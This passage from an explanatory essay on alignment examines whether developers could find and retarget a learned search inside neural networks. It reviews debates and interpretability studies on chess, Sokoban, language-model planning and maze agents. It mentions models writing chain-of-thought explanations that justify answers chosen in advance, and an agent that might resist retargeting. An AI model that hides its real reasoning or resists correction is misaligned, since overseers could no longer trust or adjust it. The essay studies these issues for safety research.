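Ruthenis added an argument that Wentworth agreed he had missed. Agents in the real world keep meeting new situations, so they can't have memorised the right responses. If failure is fatal, only agents that can solve new problems survive. Ruthenis compared this to the way developers avoid repeating training examples. This is a good argument for flexible planning, but it doesn't show that the final goal is flexible too. The hospital's agent sees new patients every day and could plan for all of them with the same fixed goal.

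People are the best example of a planner that accepts almost any goal, because they regularly take on unfamiliar jobs. But Wentworth conceded to Shah that most people rely on stored habits most of the time and, if pressed, aren't sure what goal to give their search. Shah thought this was one reason a human would be hard to retarget.

### Shah's objections

Shah called retargeting an interesting baseline, but he preferred more complicated schemes, partly because they don't need a retargetable search. They can also benefit from weak interpretability tools that reveal too little to be useful for retargeting. For example, in debate, two AI systems argue in front of a judge, and one could point out that the other is thinking about how to make pathogens, even if the tools revealed little else.

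He also doubted that a trained system contains a retargetable search in the first place. The claim is very specific, and people know little about how intelligence is structured, so he gave it a low prior and thought it needed strong evidence. He found the arguments for it relatively weak.

He also argued that search takes a lot of computation. A model that can do 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or even a million, but then most of the narrowing happens when it chooses which plans to consider. Narrowing 10¹⁰⁰ plans down to one takes about 332 bits of optimisation. Comparing a million plans provides only about 20 bits, so the other 312 come from whatever process proposed those plans.

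If training tuned the search to propose plans that suit the old goal, changing how the final plan is chosen would achieve little. The hospital's agent might propose a million schedules that all turn patients away, then pick the one the doctor would dislike least.

This objection puzzled Wentworth because it seemed to treat search as brute-force guessing, and he cited A* and problem relaxation in reply. As the maze example showed, his reply works only if the network generates its heuristics from the goal it receives. Shah's calculation doesn't show whether a network would do this or store ready-made heuristics.

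### A system that calls a search and a system that is one

Shah then distinguished two designs that he thought people might be confusing. In the first, a larger system calls a search as a subroutine. The larger system forms a useful subgoal, writes it up as a problem with suitable heuristics, runs the search and carries out the result. In the second, the whole system is a search. It has a model of the world, a set of possible actions and one built-in goal, and it always takes the first step of the best plan it finds.

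Each design creates a problem for retargeting. If the search is a subroutine, it accepts many goals, but the part of the system that chooses those goals determines what the system does, so developers would have to align that part. If the whole system is a search, its goal is worth replacing, but it has only ever had one. Shah saw no reason why gradient descent wouldn't fill the search with heuristics that work only for that goal.

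Wentworth said he had roughly the first design in mind, except that the search would form many of its own subgoals and either generate its heuristics or take them from a general-purpose library. Shah was surprised, because he didn't consider such a system a mesa-optimizer and couldn't see what its objective would be. He also asked why gradient descent hadn't already put in a fixed concept of reward, if developers could replace the goal-choosing part with a fixed concept without crippling the system.

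Wentworth's answer was to change only the outermost call. This largely resolves the dilemma, because the search would still have to accept other goals for its subproblems even if gradient descent had fixed the outermost goal. In that case, the system would be a mesa-optimizer.

Shah accepted that this structure was plausible. He said recursion was the main thing he had overlooked, and that his efficiency argument didn't clearly apply to such a system. But he expected more problems to appear once somebody worked out the details, and he still expected real systems to be much more closely tuned to their training domains, with search playing a minor role. By the end, their disagreement was mostly about how likely the structure was, and neither could settle that by argument.

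### What Stockfish would lose

The commenter who brought up Stockfish objected more broadly that the best algorithms for a given amount of computation can't be very retargetable. Stockfish's search could be retargeted to maximise its number of pawns, but its specialised knowledge about winning couldn't.

The commenter's goal was to maximise the largest number of pawns a player ever has, which is trivial if taken literally, because a player starts with eight and can never gain another. The example works better if the goal is to finish the game with as many pawns as possible. Stockfish's evaluation would then often be misleading. It rates turning a pawn into a queen very highly, since a queen usually wins the game, but this uses up a pawn. The engine could still follow the rules and search several moves ahead, but its evaluations of the positions it reached would be poor.

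The commenter thought that finding equally good heuristics for pawns would probably take a separate learning process. They may not even exist. Similarly, an AI might have a concept of human values without being able to estimate how an action today would affect them in ten years, and retargeting its search toward that concept wouldn't give it this ability.

The same commenter expected good heuristics to multiply a system's speed, not just add a little to it, and compared random sorting with quicksort, a standard sorting method. Shuffling ten cards until they are in order takes 3.6 million shuffles on average, while quicksort needs about 24 comparisons. The example shows how much faster a good method can be, but quicksort is also easy to retarget. With a different rule for comparing two cards, it will sort by suit instead of number just as quickly. Its heuristic exploits the structure of ordering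 in general, and Wentworth expects a general search to have heuristics of this kind.

One reply accepted that most tasks favour specialised methods, but pointed out that a system built from them wouldn't be generally intelligent, and that most of the extreme risk comes from general systems. Another argued that large networks trained on varied data seem to learn techniques that work beyond that data, and that a system that can do this across many environments should also be able to work towards new goals.

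The original commenter answered that general ability is uneven. People have general ability, but they find some goals much harder to optimise for than others, and are far better at pursuing status than they would be at building large cubes of iron. They also build specialised tools instead of relying on thought alone, and a general AI would probably do the same. It could then face its own version of the alignment problem, because training a tool on something measurable is easier than training it on human values.

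The other participant replied that the retargeted system didn't need to be equally good at everything. People with tools to retarget one AI could probably retarget all the relevant ones, and these would pursue human values inefficiently but well enough. The commenter thought that even moderate competition would matter, because the performance gap could be as large as the one between modern deep learning and the methods it replaced.

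Stockfish is also an example of a system that can win despite gaps in its understanding. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* argues that the engine doesn't understand every position better than every human. But its rating of 3700 is more than 800 points above the human record, which in theory gives it odds of about 100 to 1 against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Likewise, an AI that excelled at acquiring power could defeat a retargeted one that was better at many other things. The hope that a weaker system would be enough therefore depends on retargeting nearly every powerful system, or on limiting what the others can do.

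A third commenter suggested that if developers could find the search and read its goal, they could restart training with changes meant to produce a better goal, instead of editing the goal directly. The heuristics would then develop around the better goal from the beginning. This avoids the loss of skill, but it takes more work than an edit and gives up the direct control that made retargeting attractive.

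### Whether gradient descent favours short programs

Ivan Vendrov challenged the compactness argument in August 2022, shortly before Wentworth explained what he meant by general-purpose search. Vendrov argued that gradient descent doesn't select for inner search, because a short program can take a lot of computation to run. For example, the shortest sorting program may well be one that shuffles its input until it is in order.

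Human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent instead looks for the weights that let the network give the best approximate answers with a fixed amount of computation, perhaps 50 sequential steps of 100 million multiplications each. Any computation the network uses for search isn't available for better heuristics.

Vendrov allowed for exceptions. Randomly generated mazes offer few shortcuts to learn, so search might be the best option there. Evolution is another exception, because a genome has little room to store behaviour, which favours compact methods. This weakens the comparison with people, whose brains may contain a general search partly because of a constraint that large networks don't have.

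Wentworth countered with his arguments about self-generated heuristics and recursion. Vendrov said these had moved him substantially towards expecting something like A* inside networks, despite the computation it requires. He still thought recursion helped only in recurrent networks, which pass information through the same weights repeatedly. Transformers, the design behind most language models, don't do this while computing a single word.

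Vendrov still rejected the compactness argument because he thought training favours small weights rather than short descriptions. He argued that if most of a model's weights were free to vary, developers should be able to shrink GPT-3 by a factor of 10 or 100, but in practice they had managed a factor of about two before performance fell dramatically. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, replied that having even half the directions free would make a solution much easier to find. He added that a free direction might involve many weights at once, so developers couldn't simply delete individual weights. Bushnaq had some mathematics suggesting that small weights and short descriptions might be nearly equivalent, and Vendrov said that proof of this would change his mind.

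*Searching for Search*, written later in 2022 at the AI safety company Conjecture, describes the obstacle in transformers more fully. Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, which limits how many steps a search can take in sequence. If a search needs to evaluate positions at five different layers, the network has to learn the evaluation five times. That removes much of the saving that was supposed to make search attractive, and developers would have to edit the evaluation in five places.

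These limits apply to a single pass through the network. Developers have since trained language models to write long chains of reasoning, which the models read back and continue. A model therefore applies the same weights thousands of times to one problem, a form of the recurrence Vendrov considered missing. This weakens his objection for these models, although their search might take place partly in the written text instead of entirely in the activations.

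### What the word "search" means

Some of the disagreement is about what "search" means. Vendrov meant a process that evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best. He didn't think people do this much, since they may consider only a few dozen possibilities. Under Wentworth's broader definition, people search all the time. They could therefore have agreed on everything that happens in a network and still disagreed about whether it contained a search. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, suggested calling Wentworth's idea "general-purpose planning". Wentworth kept "search" because he wanted readers to think of algorithms like A*.

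*Searching for Search* also finds problems with the standard definitions. Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as a physical process that moves towards a small set of outcomes from many starting points, despite disturbances. This works well for an agent acting on its surroundings. But when applied to the computation inside a network, it seems to include an image classifier, which turns a huge variety of pictures into a few labels and doesn't do the kind of optimization people worry about. Hubinger and colleagues avoid this problem by defining an optimizer as something that searches, but their definition then requires a definition of search.

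Familiar algorithms may also be a poor guide to what training would produce. Strong chess players remember groups of pieces as single units, which leaves them fewer possibilities to consider. Their advantage disappears when the pieces are in random positions. They can also look for threats, since every successful plan must deal with them. A network that worked this way might never represent a complete plan, so researchers looking for lists of candidate plans would find none and might wrongly conclude that it didn't search.

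The form of the goal is just as uncertain. In A* the goal is a destination, and in a chess program's tree search it is a way of scoring positions. Nobody knows what form it would take in a learned search, or how the rest of the search would use it. This is a serious gap in the retargeting plan, because developers can't insert a new goal without knowing what form it should take.

### Many drives instead of one goal

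Shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope, raises a different objection. It describes a trained agent as a collection of "shards", drives that reinforcement learning has strengthened in particular situations. For example, suppose an agent learns to solve mazes where it always starts on the left, with the exit somewhere on the right. It might learn one drive to go right and others that respond to nearby features of the maze, instead of a single goal of reaching the exit.

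Such an agent can still plan. In another of the theory's examples, a baby has a drive for juice. If remembering juice has led the baby to make plans that ended in drinking some, reinforcement strengthens the tendency to remember juice at useful moments. The drive influences the baby's planning without being a planner itself. A researcher could therefore find a general-purpose search but no single goal to replace.

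A simple formula shows the difficulty. Suppose the agent scores each plan a in context c by adding up what its drives contribute:

score(a) = Σ wᵢ(c) · uᵢ(a)

Here uᵢ is how well the plan satisfies drive i, and wᵢ is how active that drive is in the context. Suppose the hospital's agent has three drives, and developers replace the strongest with the doctor's intentions. The other two favour empty beds and few complaints. Plan A scores 10 on the doctor's intentions and 0 on the other two drives, while plan B scores 4 on the doctor's intentions and 10 on each of the other two.

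On a quiet day the weights might be 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so plan A outscores plan B by 8 to 5.2. On a crowded day they might be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and plan B wins by 7 to 5. Developers who tested the agent only on quiet days would think they had retargeted it.

They could try to disconnect every drive and give the planner one goal, much as Wentworth imagined doing to a human. This might work if all the drives affected the planner in the same place. It would be harder if some, like the juice drive, changed what the agent remembers or notices.

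Shard theory is still mostly informal. Turner has said that it did not yet make precise predictions, and critics want to know how a collection of drives becomes a capable, coherent agent. If the drives merge into one goal as the agent becomes more capable, retargeting might become possible later, but developers would have to do it after the drives merged and before the agent could resist.

### What each view predicts inside a network

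Wentworth expects researchers to find a reusable search module that takes in an explicit objective. He also thinks a system might improve suddenly when it learns such a search, especially if it already has many general heuristics. Shah's view allows for some search too, but a smaller amount that depends heavily on knowledge tuned to the training tasks. Shard theory is compatible with either amount of search, and differs mainly in what it says about goals. The three views therefore lead to different expectations:

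| What researchers could examine | General-purpose search | Mostly tuned heuristics | Shards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the goal is | In an input to the outermost call | Spread through knowledge built for the training tasks | In several drives that are active in different contexts |
| How tasks share machinery | The same search handles many tasks and their subproblems | Different tasks rely largely on different machinery | Drives may share a planner |
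| What happens after an edit to one goal | The system pursues the new goal about as skilfully as the old one | Much of its skill is lost, or it keeps proposing plans suited to the old goal | The new goal wins in some contexts and loses in others |
| What happens in unfamiliar situations | The system makes new plans for the same goal | It does worse where its stored knowledge no longer applies | It may competently pursue different goals in different contexts |

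## Evidence of planning inside trained networks

Wentworth, Shah and the shard theorists expect to find different things inside a capable network, so one way to make progress is to examine trained networks. The most detailed studies so far are of game-playing networks, with some work on language models. They provide good evidence of planning, but a network can plan in ways that are not very useful for retargeting.

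A network looks ahead if it represents a future step and uses it to choose the current one. It searches if it also compares several plans and picks the best. Retargeting also needs the search to take its goal as an input. A chess player who sees a forced checkmate and plays it has looked ahead, and one who compares three attacks and picks the best has searched. Neither has shown that they could play as skilfully for another goal, such as losing all their pieces.

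### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine built like AlphaZero. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) removes the tree search and studies only the network that proposes moves. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and reaches a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess without any outside search. It has a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, which makes information easier to locate.

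Jenner and colleagues collected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a weaker one didn't. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. If the network looks ahead, what it computes about h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

The researchers tested this with activation patching. They made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that changed the network's chosen move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied activations from the altered position into a run on the original, one square and one layer at a time, and measured the change in the log-odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)).

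At layer 10, patching the square where the player's *second* move would land lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the landing squares of the player's two moves, the most influential square in each puzzle lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the square of the second move back to the square of the first. Setting the single attention weight for that route to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. A probe also predicted the second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

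This is strong evidence of look-ahead, because the interventions show that the network uses what it represents. It isn't yet evidence of search, since the study followed only one line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares lines.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) looked for comparisons between alternative lines of play in 609 puzzles where the network was about equally likely to choose either of two first moves, each leading to a different second move. Patching the square of the second move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as expected if it were weighing the two against each other. Cruz also found traces of the player's third and fourth moves, though the fourth was hard to read.

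These results come closer to search, but Cruz couldn't rule out sophisticated pattern matching. The head that Jenner and colleagues found plays a similar role for the player's second, third and fourth moves, which suggests a reusable procedure. But it responds only to certain arrangements of squares and matters most when checkmate is near, while another head matters more in other positions. I take this as evidence that the network compares lines in a limited way, using mechanisms specialized for chess.

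### When the network finds the answer and drops it

Look-ahead inside a network doesn't necessarily control its output. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same network with the logit lens, a technique that shows which move the network would choose if its remaining layers contributed nothing. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, along with 23,601 comparable ones that the network solved.

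The look-ahead was still working in the forgotten puzzles. Patching and probing gave much the same pattern as before, with somewhat smaller effects. In 97% of these puzzles, the network estimated a better game result after the correct move than after the move it chose. The correct move was usually a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers contain a learned preference for safe play. They tested this by steering the network at layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, which recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 more and lost 129 it had solved before. The researchers also calculated the targets that the training procedure would have produced for the forgotten positions, which put 93.1% of their weight on the correct move. The preference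 is therefore probably a habit that works in ordinary games, but that the network also applies in positions where safe play fails.

Developers could retarget a search, confirm that it finds good plans for the new goal, and still see other parts of the network discard those plans, so they would have to test what the whole system does after the edit.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull the boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network that learned the game from rewards alone, without a built-in search or model of the rules. It runs three layers three times before each move. The network solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move, which suggested that it was planning.

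In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a network of this kind to predict, for each square, whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. The predictions formed paths from boxes to targets. These paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, and the network sometimes abandoned a route that turned out to be blocked. The researchers then chose plans themselves and altered the activations to make the agent form and carry them out.

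They tested those edits on 200 levels they had designed by hand. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used harder standard levels, where their probe could predict over 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. To edit the plan, they changed the activations h just enough to bring the probe's score for a new direction up to a chosen level α:

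h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − p · h)

Here p is the probe's direction. If the score for "push up" is 4 and α is 30, the edit raises the score by 26. If the score is already above 30, the edit changes nothing.

On average, the box went in the intended direction 49.3% of the time. In some of the failures, the intended move would have trapped the box, for example against a wall. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the figure rose to 82.5%. The network's plan therefore affects its behaviour. But when the researchers stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed that, because the edits hadn't changed its goal.

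### Extra time to think

Taufeeque and colleagues also studied what happens when the network sees the same position several times before it may move. Six of these thinking steps raised the solve rate by 4.7%, though the group's later paper reports the same gain with ten. The benefit was larger on harder levels and declined slightly after 16 steps. The network's plans became longer and more accurate during these steps. On levels that it could solve only with the extra steps, the network without them pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early.

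The network sometimes gains extra planning time by walking in a circle without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward. During these circles, the accuracy of the plan improved by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 at other times. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles, so most of them seem to help with planning.

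Even so, in 2024 the researchers concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search. They found no sign that it held several plans at once and assigned each a value. The thinking time a level needed also didn't match the number of positions A* would have to open. Failed probes are weak evidence, though, as *Searching for Search* had warned.

### How the Sokoban network chooses a route

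Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights in the group's next study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, and came to a different conclusion. They found that the network stores its plan in what they call path channels, each of which is a grid of activations covering the board. In a "right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means that a box there will move right.

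They checked this by erasing what the channels had stored from earlier steps. The solve rate fell by 57.6% when they did this to the 59 path channels and by 10.5% when they did it to the other 37. Doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the rate by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

The weights between these channels extend a path from both the box and the target, either straight ahead or around a corner. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along the path and erase it. When there are two possible routes for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. When the researchers removed the weights that do this, both routes stayed active.

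A simplified example shows how this can pick the shorter route. Suppose one route needs six pushes and another ten, and each grows by one square per cycle from both ends. The shorter route joins up after three cycles and the longer one after five, which leaves two cycles for the shorter route to suppress the other. The network selects the shorter route without calculating the length of either.

I think this counts as a search over alternatives, since the network represents competing routes and selects one. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the agent a mesa-optimizer. That claim is harder to accept under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires an objective represented inside the system. Taufeeque and colleagues point to the path activations, which behave somewhat like estimates of how good each move is. But training penalized the agent for every step, and the activations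 don't include that penalty. The agent prefers short routes because of how the paths grow, so there is no stored preference for developers to overwrite.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

The best-known evidence from a language model comes from a couplet that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Anthropic explains that this line had to rhyme and make sense, and its researchers expected the model to write word by word without much forethought.

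Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found instead that features for possible rhymes were active at the line break, before the second line began. They identified these features with a method related to sparse autoencoders. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made the model end the second line with "habit", and adding the "green" feature made it end with "green". These interventions worked only at the line break.

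This is look-ahead, and a causal test supports it. The model also had more than one candidate available, although that doesn't show that it compared complete lines. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that other language models have planning circuits similar to those in Haiku.

A model that chooses a rhyme early may still be planning less than it appears to. It could have "rabbit" ready at the line break and then write the middle of the line without taking that word into account. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* therefore uses a stricter test, in which a representation must help cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models pass this test in simple cases. They have features for "accountant" that make them write "an" instead of "a", and removing those features changes the output. In couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even large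 ones seldom planned far ahead. Steering them towards a chosen word produced some planning, with more in larger models.

### A shared workspace

A planned word is a very small goal, but retargeting would need a concept such as "what the doctor intends" to guide many different kinds of thinking. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a "global workspace" that might make this possible. The term comes from a theory about the brain, in which a small part of what the brain processes becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning while the rest stays automatic.

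Researchers developed a tool called the Jacobian lens. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), it measures the average effect of activations on later outputs across many contexts, which identifies concepts the model is ready to put into words. The researchers call the resulting set of representations the J-space. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache place the J-space in a band of intermediate layers.

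An online summary, *A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*, describes the causal results. Once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, the model still talked normally but could no longer do more demanding tasks. The J-space also carries information the model needs for reasoning tasks, even though its activations are smaller than many others.

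If these results hold up, the workspace would be a natural place for developers to look for a goal. But many processes can share a concept there, so finding a concept in the workspace doesn't show that a search is pursuing it. If "empty beds" were active while the hospital's agent was planning, it could be the agent's goal, a constraint or just the subject of the last message. The tool also selects concepts by their effect on the model's later output, so it could miss a goal that shapes the agent's plans but isn't ready to be put into words.

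### When the search is in the text

Reasoning models do much of their work in a written chain of thought, where they propose an approach, find a problem and try another. Sandmann and colleagues compare this to chess, where Leela's network guides a tree search much as the language model guides a search through possible chains of thought. Agents add another layer of search when software around the model prompts it for several plans, scores them and runs the best.

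In such a system, the goal may be a sentence. Suppose the hospital's agent starts with the instruction "keep the number of returning patients low", writes out three schedules and chooses one. Developers could easily retarget this search by replacing the instruction with "do what each patient's doctor intends" and running the same process again, without finding a circuit or learning the network's internal format. People do this kind of retargeting every time they write a new prompt.

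However, the text may not contain the real decision. *What's the plan?* cites a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues nudged models towards wrong answers and found that the models often wrote explanations to justify those answers. Later work found the same in newer reasoning models. A model that does this must represent the suggested answer before it writes the explanation. The hospital's agent could likewise choose a schedule before writing anything, then write a comparison that favoured it. Changing the written comparison would then have no effect on the choice.

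Developers can test whether a model relies on its written reasoning by editing the text partway through and letting the model continue. If they delete the reason for rejecting a schedule and the model still rejects it, the written reason probably didn't cause the rejection. This method applies the idea of activation patching to sentences. The result could change as training continues, because reinforcement learning trains the model on its successful chains of thought. A step that once had to be written out might later happen within a single pass through the network.

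Search run by ordinary software is easier to inspect, but it still depends on what the network suggests. AlphaZero's tree search, for example, chooses which move to examine next by looking for the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result found for the move so far, P is the probability the network gave it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries for all moves. The constant c sets how much P counts.

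Suppose c = 1 and a position has a quiet move and a winning sacrifice. The network gives the quiet move a probability of 0.9 and the sacrifice 0.05. The quiet move has an average result of 0.2, and the sacrifice's average result is set to 0 until the search tries it. The search will examine the quiet move 45 times before it first tries the sacrifice. If the network had given the moves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.25, the search would examine the quiet move only four times first.

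Sandmann and colleagues saw this effect in Leela. The full engine solved the forgotten puzzles with enough search, but it needed more search with the network's final layer than with the layer before it. Changing the goal in the software would not change the network's suggestions, so the search would still spend most of its time on moves that are good for winning.

Language models have an advantage here because their suggestions depend on the instruction. An agent that reads "do what the doctor intends" can propose different schedules from the start. But habits from training may affect how the model interprets the instruction. If training rewarded empty beds, the agent might describe early discharge as what the doctor wants. Putting the goal in text makes it easy to change, but the model must still be trained to pursue it, so the inner alignment problem remains.

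### How close this comes to a retargetable search

Retargeting needs a search that developers can separate from the rest of the network. The Sokoban network comes closest, because researchers can identify the channels that hold the plan and the weights that extend it, and they understand these well enough to improve them. The network learned on 10-by-10 boards, but Taufeeque and colleagues got it to solve a 40-by-40 level by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4. Leela's search is harder to separate, because the attention heads that help it examine future moves probably do simpler jobs as well. Changing them could damage its ordinary play.

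The search must also take its goal as an input. The Sokoban network does this in a limited sense. It gets the positions of the targets from the image of the board and its paths grow backwards from them, so moving a target gives it a new destination. But the job of pushing boxes onto targets is built into the weights, and nobody has found an input that would make the network push boxes into corners instead. Changing its targets by editing its internal representations is also difficult. When Taufeeque and colleagues edited the network's representation of which target it would fill next, the agent's behaviour changed as intended in only 4.6% of cases on average, and 13.2% by the more generous measure. Leela has no comparable input, since it learned only to win.

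Wentworth's argument is about a search that works across many kinds of problem. The Sokoban network can handle larger levels and more boxes than it saw in training, but only in Sokoban. Language models work across many domains, and the J-space suggests that their tasks share concepts. It is not yet known whether the tasks also share a planner. Researchers could test this by finding the circuits a model uses to plan a rhyme and those it uses to plan a timetable, then disabling each in turn. If the model has one general search, damaging it should impair both kinds of planning.

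## Experiments that change what a network pursues

Researchers can try to change what a network pursues without first finding a complete search process inside it. In the Sokoban and rhyming experiments, they temporarily changed the networks' plans, but the networks still solved puzzles or wrote verse. In other experiments, researchers have tried to change the goal itself.

An edit retargets a system if the system then pursues the new goal competently, even in new situations, and stops pursuing the old one. Suppose developers edit the hospital's agent so that it does what the doctor intends instead of keeping the number of returning patients low. To test its competence, they could compare it with an agent trained for the new goal from the start. If the unedited agent follows the doctor's intentions in 60% of cases, the edited one in 84%, and the one trained from the start in 90%, the edit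 has gained 24 of a possible 30 percentage points.

The developers could test the agent in a new situation by taking away a scanner and seeing whether the agent finds another way to do what the doctor wants. If the edit had only pushed the agent towards certain actions, the agent would keep trying to book the missing scanner. To check that the old goal is gone, the developers need cases where the two goals conflict, such as a patient whom the doctor wants to see again within the month, because in most other cases an agent with its old goal could look as if it had the new one.

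### The mouse and the cheese

The best-known attempt comes from a team supervised by Turner, who helped develop shard theory. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to guide a mouse through random mazes to a piece of cheese. The network has 3.5 million parameters and no memory, and it chooses each move from an image of the whole maze. In training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead.

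The researchers examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square, so the mouse had to choose. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Using three distances, they could predict its choice with 82.4% accuracy. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was a few steps away, close in a straight line, or near the top-right corner. The straight-line distance seemed to matter even after accounting for the number of steps, although the mouse has to walk around walls. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has several goals that become active in different contexts, as shard theory predicts.

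About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that covers the maze. The researchers looked through them and found 11 with high values where the cheese was. They then replaced the activations in these channels with those from other mazes. The mouse's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the mouse mostly through the cheese's location, but they also carry a little other information.

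To redirect the mouse, the researchers set a single activation in one of these channels to a high value, as if there were cheese at the corresponding place. This changed one number out of 32,768, and the mouse often walked to that place and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect for every square of a maze, they removed the real cheese and calculated

P = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

pᵢ is the probability that the mouse takes the right step at the i-th square of the shortest path to the target, so P is an average probability per step. In 13-by-13 mazes, P averaged 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11 edited.

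The chance of walking straight to the target is much lower than these figures. If each step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would complete the path without a mistake 1.3% of the time, or 2.6% of the time if the probability were 0.695. It could still arrive after some wrong turns, but the study doesn't report how often it did. In the comments on the team's earlier post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, one of the researchers guessed that edits would succeed about 50% of the time for the top left and 14% for the bottom right.

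The edits worked best near the mouse's usual route to the top-right corner. When the researchers edited the seven most effective channels, the average probability per step was about 0.9 for targets on that route and below 0.3 for targets 25 steps away from it. Even for distant targets, the edit made the right steps more likely than in the unedited network.

This is only partial retargeting, because the drive towards the corner is still there. The edit changes one input to the competing drive towards the cheese, which outweighs the corner drive in some places but not in others. The edit also controls only part of the cheese drive. Moving the real cheese to a square attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits did, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

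The team also tried to change the drives with steering vectors. Subtracting a "cheese vector" made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect on cheese-seeking. Adding a "top-right vector" made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it didn't make it less likely to go there. The researchers could therefore suppress the goal that training had rewarded but not the unintended one, while developers would usually want to do the reverse.

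### A new goal or a false belief

A reader of the team's post asked why they considered these channels part of the mouse's motivation, when the channels might only represent where the cheese is. For example, a person who wrongly believes her keys are in the kitchen will go there, but she still wants her keys. One of the researchers replied that any motivation must be made of simple operations that don't look like motivation individually. On this view, changing the place that attracts the mouse changes its motivation.

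The reader accepted that such edits can redirect behaviour, but doubted that they would work for a capable agent with complicated plans. For example, developers would have to work out which false belief would make the agent put red balls in a blue basket. To make the hospital's agent follow the doctor's intentions this way, they might have to convince it that everything the doctor wants will keep patients from returning. The researcher agreed and didn't think retargeting the search in a highly general AI was very practical. The team was more interested in learning how training produces goals.

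An experiment with several possible targets comes closer to swapping one goal for another. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?* summarises a University of Cape Town master's thesis about a small network that plays the game Heist. The agent has to collect blue, green and red keys, in that order, to open the locks in front of a gem. In a test maze without locks, the agent could go straight to any of the four objects, but it still collected the blue key 93% of the time.

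Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the agent collect the green key 94% of the time, and the agent could still navigate. This edit changed the agent's target much more cleanly than any in the cheese study. Other targets were harder to select. Subtracting 5.8 in the same layer led the agent to the red key 52% of the time, and the best edit for the gem, made in the first layer, worked 50% of the time. It was also hard to predict which number would select which object.

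The summary attributes the switch to the green key to how the network tracks progress through the game. Places the agent still has to visit have strongly negative activations, which rise towards zero as it collects each object. Raising all the activations therefore imitates a later stage of the game, when the blue key is already gone. If this is right, the agent behaves as if it has finished the first task and moves on to the next, so its overall goal may not have changed. The edit also puts the network in a state it doesn't reach in normal play, and may work through a different mechanism from the one that usually selects the target.

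Both edits redirected a network toward something it had already learned to approach during training. Wentworth's plan would require giving a network a goal it had never pursued, such as staying as far as possible from every key, and neither experiment did this.

Some language-model agents also represent where their goal is. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an open-weight OpenAI model navigate grids written as text. Using probes, they recovered a rough map from the model's activations, including the positions of the agent and the goal. Researchers could try editing those activations, but a probe can't show that the edit would redirect the agent.

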